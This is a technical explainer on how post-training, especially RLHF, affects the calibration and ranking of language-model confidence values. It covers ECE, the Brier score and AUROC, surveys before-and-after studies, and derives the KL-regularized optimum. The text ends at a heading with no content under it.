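# Calibration after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the use of confidence values as ranking thresholds

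## Confidence, calibration and ranking

A confidence value is any number that people take as a sign of how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. They may read it as a probability, expecting about 80 of every 100 answers marked 0.8 to be right, or use it only to rank answers, for instance to send the lowest-ranked ones to a human reviewer. Companies turn a raw language model into a chat assistant through further training, much of it based on human judgements of its answers. That training often makes the confidence values inaccurate as probabilities but can still leave the ranking usable, hence the advice to use them only for ranking.

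### Three numbers from one question

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) asked 14 chat models multiple-choice questions. One question was how nitrogen can return directly from the atmosphere to the lithosphere, Earth's rocky outer layer, and options A to D were lightning, cellular respiration, air pollution and condensation. They instructed the models to reply with only the letter.

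A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Before each new token it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(L(y;x))}{\sum_{z}\exp(L(z;x))}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $L(y;x)$ is the logit of a candidate token $y$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Suppose the letters A, B, C and D have logits 5, 2, 3 and 1, and all other tokens score too low to matter. The probabilities are then about 0.83, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.02, so a model that always takes the most likely token answers A.

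The **answer-token probability**, here 0.83, is the probability the model assigned to the token that states its answer. Plaut and colleagues call it the maximum softmax probability. Models sometimes write a few words around the answer letter, so the researchers searched each response for the token that stated it and recorded that token's probability. The search failed in 0.3% of responses, and for these they recorded a zero and counted the answer as wrong. When an answer is several tokens long, each token has its own probability, and researchers often take the geometric mean so that the answer does not score low merely because of its length.

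The **logit margin** is the top logit minus the runner-up's, here 5 − 3 = 2. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels in their ratio, so the margin is also the difference between their logarithms. A margin of 2 makes A about 7.4 times as probable as C ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). This ratio compares two tokens and does not measure the chance that A is right.

**Verbalized confidence** is a confidence that the model writes as part of its reply. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried asking for an answer and a probability together, asking for the probability in a second round, and asking for several guesses with a probability each. They also let models choose from phrases such as "almost certain", which they converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people. Verbalized confidence can be used even when a company does not release token probabilities.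 To compare it with the model's underlying probabilities in such cases, Tian and colleagues had to estimate those probabilities by sampling ten answers to each question and counting how often the most common one appeared.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model's token probabilities may be trustworthy when its verbalized confidence is not, or the other way round. Even the token probability of a fixed answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the probability of answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Interpreting a confidence value therefore requires knowing how it was obtained.

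### The stages of training

The logits also depend on the model's stage of training. In **pretraining**, developers train a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. The resulting base model continues a prompt but doesn't necessarily answer it. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model from Meta's Llama family was given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated scraps of web text. A model with further training answered the same prompt in two tidy sentences.

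All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with **supervised fine-tuning**, in which developers continue next-token training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. The model learns the question-and-reply format from these examples.

In **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. Lambert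 stresses that the signal in RLHF applies to the whole response, whereas fine-tuning works token by token.

**Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards** (RLVR) is the newest stage. It replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution or whether a program passes its tests. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), these rule-based rewards have worked better than reward models for training models that reason at length.

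In this basic form, neither kind of reward encourages a model to have calibrated probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report documented a loss of calibration after RLHF.

### Calibration and how to measure it

The standard definition comes from work on image and document classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

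$$\Pr(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Of 100 predictions at 0.8, one should expect 80 to be correct. The property belongs to a collection of answers, and a single answer is simply right or wrong. Nor can anyone check the definition literally, because in a finite sample hardly any two answers have exactly the same confidence. The usual remedy is to group nearby values into bins. The **expected calibration error**, or ECE, compares accuracy with average confidence inside each bin and averages the gaps:

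$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. For example, a model might give 100 answers, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. If 48 of the 60 and 22 of the 40 are right, the accuracies are 0.80 and 0.55. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Both bins are overconfident, but an underconfident bin would also add to the ECE because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap.

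Researchers calculate ECE in different ways, so figures from different papers can't be compared without checking the definitions. Guo and colleagues divided the confidence scale into bins of equal width, while Plaut and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers in each. Tian and colleagues describe their version as an average of squared gaps, which would turn the 0.08 above into 0.007.

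The **Brier score** needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If an answer has a true chance $a$ of being right and the model reports $q$, the expected penalty is $a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2$. Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(q-a)$, so the penalty is smallest exactly when $q = a$. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. For the 100 answers above, the Brier score is 0.202. Replacing the two confidence values with the observed accuracies, 0.80 and 0.55, would lower it only to 0.195, so miscalibration accounts for little of the score. Most of it arises because even the better group contains 12 wrong answers and the worse group contains 22 right ones.

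### Ranking and how to measure it

The **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence values separate right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that ties get half credit. A perfect ordering scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The 100 answers contain 70 right and 30 wrong, so there are 2,100 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher value in 864 of them and the two tie in 972, so the AUROC is (864 + 972/2) / 2,100, or about 0.64.

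AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so stretching or shrinking their scale does not change it. In Kim and Kang's experiment with prompts, the average AUROC of the token probabilities rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answers. A change of scale cannot explain this increase, so the prompt must have changed the ranking of the answers.

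AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but someone filtering answers uses only one. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) use two simpler measures to evaluate a classifier that may decline to answer. **Coverage** is the share of answers whose confidence passes the threshold, and **selective risk** is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the ranking is any good, also lowers selective risk by an amount that depends on the confidence score. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same kind of network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, the error rate among accepted images was about 10% with the plain softmax probability and more than 20% with a score based on how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network.

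A model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to rank its answers, and it can rank them perfectly while being badly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense imagine a model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is tied, and no threshold can separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. This is a weakness of ECE as a target. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) remark in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can get a perfect score by reporting it as the confidence for every answer. Plaut and colleagues describe the opposite case, a hypothetical model whose confidence is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. The 0.8 is badly calibrated because none of those answers is correct, yet every correct answer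 still ranks above every incorrect one.

The table sets both beside the worked example, with 70% accuracy in each case so that the figures are comparable.

| Confidence values | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Lowest error a threshold can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.64 | 20%, at 60% coverage |
| 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 | 30%, at full coverage |
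| 0.9 when right, 0.8 when wrong | 0.31 | 0.199 | 1.00 | 0%, at 70% coverage |

The model with the worst ECE has a slightly better Brier score than the others, and the perfectly calibrated model has the worst Brier score. The Brier score improves with both calibration and separation, so a good score does not show which of them a model has.

Researchers disagree on whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less interpretable than a calibration measure and less useful in deployment. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because verbalized confidence is often on the wrong scale, and a calibration measure would penalize this even when the values rank the answers correctly. Mucsányi and colleagues take a middle position. They define a ranking condition, weaker than calibration, under which an answer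 with a higher true chance of being right must have a higher confidence value. They argue that this condition is enough for filtering out doubtful answers with a threshold.

### Two ways to choose a cut-off

Good ranking is enough only if the threshold suits the model's confidence values. A firm that can tolerate 5% error might accept every answer with confidence above 0.95. Plaut and colleagues note that, for a calibrated model, answering only above $1-\varepsilon$ keeps the chance of a wrong answer to at most $\varepsilon$, and no labelled answers are needed to choose the threshold. This guarantee does not hold for a miscalibrated model. In the worked example, a user who tolerates 10% error and accepts everything at 0.9 gets 20% error. The threshold can also be too strict. For the model whose confidence is 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong, a threshold of 0.95 rejects every answer, although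 0.85 would have kept all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

The cut-off can instead be set by observed error. One sorts answers already marked right or wrong by confidence, tries thresholds along the list, and keeps one at which the error among the accepted answers stays within the limit, with some allowance for chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure is broadly similar and does not require the score to be a probability. Plaut and colleagues chose thresholds by the points each earned on only 20 labelled questions per model, where wrong answers lost points and abstentions did not. The resulting cut-off might be 0.62, 0.997, or a logit margin of 3. Its error rate comes from the labelled answers, and the size of the number does not indicate how the same cut-off would perform on another model or another kind of question.

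## What measurements before and after post-training show

A threshold chosen for one version of a model may not suit the next, because post-training changes the confidence values. Researchers measure this change by asking a model the same questions before and after post-training. The first such comparisons, in 2022 and 2023, led to the common view that base models are calibrated and chat models are not. Experiments from 2026 found a change in the same direction in newer models, but its size varied greatly between models.

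### GPT-4 before and after

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), one for the pretrained model and one for the post-trained model. Both use the same subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter, grouped these probabilities into bins, and plotted the share of correct options in each bin. A perfectly calibrated model would produce points on the diagonal. OpenAI describes the pretrained model as highly calibrated and states that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

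These plots count each question four times, once for each option, and three of the four options are wrong. An ECE calculated this way is not comparable with one calculated from only a model's top answers. Suppose a model always gives one letter a probability of 0.95 and splits the rest equally among the other three, at about 0.017 each, and its top letter is right 75% of the time. The ECE for top answers alone is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. If the errors are spread evenly, each of the other letters is right 8.3% of the time, a gap of 0.067. The ECE for all four options is then (0.20 + 3 × 0.067) / 4 = 0.10, half the ECE for top answers alone.

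Post-training hardly changed GPT-4's average accuracy. OpenAI gave both versions 28 multiple-choice exams or parts of exams, and the average score was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF. Scores on individual exams changed much more. On the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, taken by American high school students, the microeconomics score fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, while the chemistry score rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. The stable average suggests that post-training changed the confidence values without removing much knowledge, but this evidence is indirect because the exams were not the MMLU questions in the plots, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing each answer.

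The plots also can't show which part of post-training worsened calibration, because they only compare the model before and after all of it. OpenAI mentions supervised fine-tuning data, RLHF and an extra reward from GPT-4 classifiers that checked how the model handled unsafe requests.

### One temperature for three tests

Researchers at Anthropic had seen a similar change a year earlier. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) mainly studied base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, but it also reports a "quick experiment" on models that had gone through RLHF to make them helpful and harmless. These models looked badly miscalibrated on three sets of questions. Dividing all logits by a temperature of $T = 2.5$ before the softmax, a method called temperature scaling, largely repaired calibration on all three.

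Dividing the four logits from the earlier example (5, 2, 3 and 1) by 2.5 gives 2, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.4. The probability of A falls from 0.83 to 0.51 and that of C rises from 0.11 to 0.23, but A is still the most likely answer. If dividing all the logits by the same number removes most of the calibration error, the training must mainly have sharpened the probabilities by a similar factor everywhere. Kadavath and colleagues mention an earlier result that fits this explanation, in which RLHF models tested for gender bias scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. But they warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

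OpenAI and Anthropic had both tested their own models, which outsiders could not examine. Tian and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-2-70B, for which Meta had released both the base and chat versions. They used questions that call for a short written answer instead of a letter, drawn from TriviaQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The chat version generally had a worse ECE. It also had a smaller area under the curve that plots accuracy among accepted answers against coverage, a measure of selective accuracy.

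The fall in selective accuracy suggests that post-training may harm the ranking of confidence values as well as their scale. But selective accuracy also falls when a model gets more answers wrong, even if the ranking is no worse. Plaut and colleagues studied 14 chat models using AUROC, which is less directly tied to overall accuracy.

For the chat version alone, Tian and colleagues report an ECE of 0.151 on TriviaQA, 0.266 on SciQ and 0.405 on TruthfulQA. Fitting a temperature lowered these values only to 0.124, 0.189 and 0.361, a much smaller improvement than Anthropic's. Their measure of confidence may be partly responsible. They estimated it from ten sampled answers, so it was exactly 1 whenever all ten agreed. Their temperature scaling raises each probability to a power and rescales the results, which leaves a 1 unchanged.

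In their results, the choice of questions also affected calibration more than the choice of model. Across the five chat models they tested, the ECE of this sampled confidence ranged from 0.074 to 0.151 on TriviaQA and from 0.405 to 0.451 on TruthfulQA. A before-and-after comparison is therefore informative only if both versions of the model answer the same questions.

### Which stage does the damage

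Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, took LLaMA-7B, a small base model from Meta with seven billion parameters, through the stages of post-training and measured ECE along the way. They tested it on predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

Supervised fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, and how much depended on the data. Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model, worsened it more than an equally large sample from OpenAssistant, which volunteers had written. Zhu and colleagues suspect the reason is that Alpaca is less varied, since it grew out of 175 seed tasks and many of its examples resemble each other. In almost all runs, calibration also got worse as training went on. On MMLU, however, the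 first pass over OpenAssistant lowered the ECE before later passes raised it. The researchers suggest that the model was at first learning to follow instructions. A first pass over Alpaca also improved calibration on MMLU when they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

The next experiment applied PPO to the model already fine-tuned on Alpaca for three epochs. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) did not rise significantly after three rounds of RLHF. On this evidence, supervised fine-tuning harms calibration and RLHF adds little further harm, which conflicts with the usual account.

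The set-up made that result more likely, because Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA for PPO to save computing power. In their fine-tuning runs, LoRA had largely protected calibration, and further passes often changed the ECE by only about 0.001. PPO with LoRA may therefore have had little chance to do harm. GPT-4 also ranked the responses for the preference data in place of human judges. The experiment is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can damage calibration without any reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence about RLHF that relies on human judgements and updates every weight.

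The other early comparisons don't show how much of the miscalibration comes from supervised fine-tuning and how much from reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues were not surprised by the miscalibration, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward, but they report no measurement from an intermediate stage. Tian and colleagues attribute the change in Llama-2-70B to RLHF, although the chat version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. The split probably depends on the data and on how strongly each stage changes the model.

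### Six open models in 2026

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports tests of six newer models whose developers had released both a base and an instruct version. For the claim that post-training harms calibration, it cites the three early studies by OpenAI, Kadavath and Tian, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025). It examines whether the harm comes from the training itself or from the chat template, the fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier studies had tested post-trained models only inside that format.

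They therefore tested each model on MMLU in three conditions: the base version with a plain prompt, the instruct version with the same plain prompt, and the instruct version with the chat template. They used the probability of the answer letters as the measure of confidence. The table gives the ECE in each condition, rounded to three decimals, and the change in accuracy from the base version to the instruct version with the chat template.

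| Model | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat template | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% → 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% → 74.5% |

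The average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.193 with the plain prompt and to 0.220 with the chat template. The template accounts for about a sixth of the total increase, and training for the rest. All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated. Their Brier scores also got worse, so the gain in accuracy did not make up for the loss of calibration.

The increase in ECE varied widely between models. It was about 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B. In each of the three families, calibration worsened less in the larger model than in the smaller one, but two sizes per family are too few to establish a rule. The developers used different data and methods, and each instruct version went through all of its developer's post-training, so the comparison does not show whether supervised fine-tuning, preference training or some later stage worsened calibration in any of these models.

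Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options, like OpenAI's plots, but the values look more like those for top answers alone. With the chat template, Gemma 3 4B got 41.9% of the questions wrong. If it had put all its probability on one letter every time, its ECE and Brier score would both have been about 0.21 over all four options, or about 0.42 for the top answer alone. The published values are 0.421 and 0.416. Comparisons within the table should still hold, but its numbers should not be compared with an ECE that clearly covers all four options.

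### Answers presented as the model's own

A user can also ask a model how likely a given answer is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. They asked whether an answer was correct and measured the probability of the token "true", known as P(True). They also asked for a percentage, and for a phrase from a seven-step scale running from "very low" to "very high". With each method, they presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, so three of every four answers were wrong. For every model and method, the ECE was higher in the instruct version than in the base version, with or without the chat template.

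The percentages stated by the instruct models were especially poorly calibrated. With the chat template, their ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. A model that stated 95% for every option would score 0.70, since only a quarter of the options are right. The highest values suggest that some models stated high percentages almost regardless of the option. Tian and colleagues had found that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their sampled probabilities, but they tested only models' confidence in their own guesses, which is a different task, so the two results do not directly conflict.

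In a further experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for phrases. The ECE was also higher, by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively. Only one option can be right, so the confidence values for the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's turn.

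The researchers call this an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers. The wording may explain part of the effect, because the prompts for percentages asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. The pattern also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options, where the average differences were mostly smaller.

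This matters for before-and-after comparisons because a base model normally receives plain text without separate turns. A study that asks a chat model to judge its own previous answer therefore measures the combined effect of the chat format and training. The table of answer-letter probabilities avoids this problem because its middle column shows results for the instruct model with the same prompt as the base model.

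### Mathematics and verifiable rewards

None of these comparisons isolates RLVR, the stage in which an automatic check replaces the reward model. Ma, Wen and colleagues studied its effect on mathematics in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026). They first tested several models on problems from the AMC, an American school competition, and every model had an ECE above 0.3. The models were overconfident, with accuracy far below confidence in most bins.

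Ma and colleagues call these models "base models", apparently meaning models before their own RLVR run. They then trained Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, in which it answers without reasoning at length first. Alibaba had already post-trained that model. The high ECE is therefore compatible with the low values for pretrained models on MMLU. It shows that serious overconfidence on hard mathematics was present before this RLVR run.

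In one study, Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards each answer relative to the group. Its confidence was measured on AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, with eight sampled answers per problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. This bunching near the top of the scale does not by itself change the order of the values, but it makes a threshold such as 0.95 useless for telling most of the answers apart.

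The study measured overconfidence with the **positive calibration error** (PCE), which has the same formula as ECE but counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. It used PCE because ECE can fall during training merely because the model gets more answers right. PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 during RLVR, so most of the overconfidence was already present before RLVR began.

This experiment tested one model on 30 problems, so the exact size of the increase deserves little weight. Ma and colleagues discuss both token probabilities and stated confidence, but do not specify which they plotted in this experiment. An average of 0.88 would be surprisingly high for the probability of a whole written solution, which is the product of all its token probabilities. The direction of the change fits the 2022 warning about more intensive reinforcement learning, but a rise in average confidence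 does not show whether a single temperature could undo the distortion.

### When base models are calibrated

Much of the evidence that base models are calibrated comes from multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and Kadavath and colleagues stress that calibration depends heavily on this format. The prompt has to list the options before the model answers. Otherwise, the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Including a few solved examples in the prompt also improved calibration, and larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

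A base model can also have low calibration error without knowing the answers. Zhu and colleagues tested Pythia, eight open base models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. All eight had an ECE below 0.1 when predicting the next token of ordinary text, the task used in pretraining. On MMLU, all eight did only slightly better than guessing, but their ECE still fell steadily with size as the larger models' confidence values moved into a lower and narrower range. Such a model is better calibrated because its confidence is suitably low, but it gives few right answers for a threshold to keep.

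The calibration of base models also depends on how their confidence is measured. In the 2026 experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the ECE of base models was between 0.04 and 0.10 for answer-letter probabilities, but between 0.17 and 0.52 when the same models stated a percentage for each option. For the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the ECE was 0.04 for P(True) and 0.52 for stated percentages. The claim that base models are calibrated is therefore well supported for the token probabilities of large models on lettered multiple-choice questions, but it does not extend to every confidence value obtained from them.

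Outsiders usually cannot compare a closed model's calibration before and after post-training. OpenAI published this comparison for GPT-4, but developers of current closed models rarely do the same. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues included one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and could test only the released version. Its confidence was again higher for answers in the assistant's turn, by 0.076 to 0.222 depending on the method. This shows a bias in the released model, but without a base version, nobody outside the company can tell how much calibration the model lost in post-training.

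## How preference training changes the probabilities

The training objectives help explain why post-training worsens calibration and why the size of the effect varies so much between models. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, whereas reinforcement learning pushes them towards the answer that scores best. How far they move depends on the rewards and the training settings.

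### Matching frequencies or maximizing reward

Suppose that a model cannot tell 100 two-option training questions apart, and that A is the right answer to 70 of them and B to the other 30. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, developers minimize the **log loss**, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives A the probability $q$ every time, its average loss is

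$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

The derivative is zero at $q = 0.7$, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. At $q = 0.99$ the loss is 1.39, because the 30 questions with answer B become very costly. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives the general form: the expected log loss is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change, plus the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** between the data and the model. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ this divergence is

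$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between the distribution of answers in the training text and the model's distribution is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the text. These probabilities are calibrated only if answers with a given frequency in the text are correct about that often. If 70% of the text on a question repeats a misconception, the model minimizes its loss by giving the misconception a probability of 0.7.

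Suppose answer A is right for 70% of questions and answer B for the other 30%, and the model gets one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability $q$, its expected reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$. This increases with $q$, so the reward is highest at $q = 1$. Always answering A gets 0.70 points per question on average, while matching the frequencies ($q = 0.7$) gets 0.58. The reward-maximizing model therefore assigns A a probability of 100%, even though A is wrong for 30% of questions.

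Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the general result distribution collapse. Pure reward maximization puts all probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several outputs if they tie. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They add that a collapsed model loses the full distribution over outputs, which had been a way to measure its uncertainty.

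### The optimum with a KL penalty

In RLHF, developers usually limit the collapse by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage, known as the reference model. For a given prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the new probability of response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its old probability, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the two sums combine into one:

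$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

The denominators do not generally add up to one. Dividing each of them by their sum, $Z$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The objective then becomes $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta\log Z$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is largest when the divergence is zero, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, and Fan reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

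For two responses $a$ and $b$, dividing one new probability by the other removes $Z$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

At the optimum, the log-odds of $a$ against $b$ have shifted by the reward difference divided by $\beta$. When each response is a single token, such as an answer letter, the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits. A reward difference of 0.3 with $\beta = 0.1$ adds 3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 20. With a weaker penalty, the same rewards cause a larger shift, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the full collapse.

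### A shift that keeps the order and one that changes it

Developers typically train reward models on the assumption that the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds that a person prefers the first answer to the second. Suppose that people choose between two answers in exactly the proportions in which the old model would have produced them. The reward difference then equals the model's own log-odds, and the formula above multiplies those log-odds by $1 + 1/\beta$. In general, if the reward is $c$ times the old log-probability plus a constant, then

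$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

The new distribution is the old one raised to a power and renormalized. With two options, an exponent of 2.5 raises a probability of 0.6 to 0.73, 0.7 to 0.89 and 0.9 to 0.996. If the old values were calibrated, all three answers become overconfident, but they stay in the same order. Dividing the new logits by 2.5 would restore the old probabilities exactly. This repair largely worked for Anthropic's early RLHF models. With more than two options, the new probability of the top answer also depends on how the old model divided the remaining probability among the others, so the order across questions may change.

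This case also shows how RLHF can produce overconfidence without any mistake by the raters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) works through an example with two answers and $\beta = 1$, and finds that the trained model reproduces the reward model's preference only if the reference model was indifferent between them. If the reference model gives A a probability of 0.7 and 70% of raters also prefer A, the optimal trained model gives A a probability of 0.84. Korbak and colleagues interpret the KL-regularized optimum as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as new evidence. On this reading, if raters rely on the same common knowledge as the pretraining text, they supply little new evidence, and the update counts much of the old evidence twice.

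The order can change when the reward difference varies from question to question. The table compares the power case with two questions that receive unrelated shifts.

| Case | Old probability | Old log-odds | Shift | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward follows the model's log-probability | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| | 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.30 | 0.996 |
| Reward difference varies by question | 0.6 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.97 |
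| | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

In the last two rows, the answer that had the lower confidence now has the higher one. Neither temperature scaling nor any other increasing function of the new values can restore the old order. Small differences in rater preference can cause this reversal. With $\beta = 0.1$, shifts of 3 and 0.5 correspond to reward differences of 0.3 and 0.05, so about 57% of raters prefer the first answer to its rival and 51% prefer the second answer to its own rival.

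Preference training can change how answers rank by confidence, and the new order may be better than the old one. If raters favor an answer more strongly because they know it is right, its larger gain in probability adds information about correctness and could raise the AUROC. But reward models score whole responses, so the gain can also come from tone, length or layout. An answer that tends to come with a well-liked explanation gains probability even if raters know nothing about the facts.

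The formula therefore guarantees neither a monotone distortion nor a sharper distribution. A shift of −1 would lower an answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.60. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that whether the optimum is more concentrated than the range of human responses depends on the reward, the reference model and the responses one compares it with.

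### Training that misses the optimum

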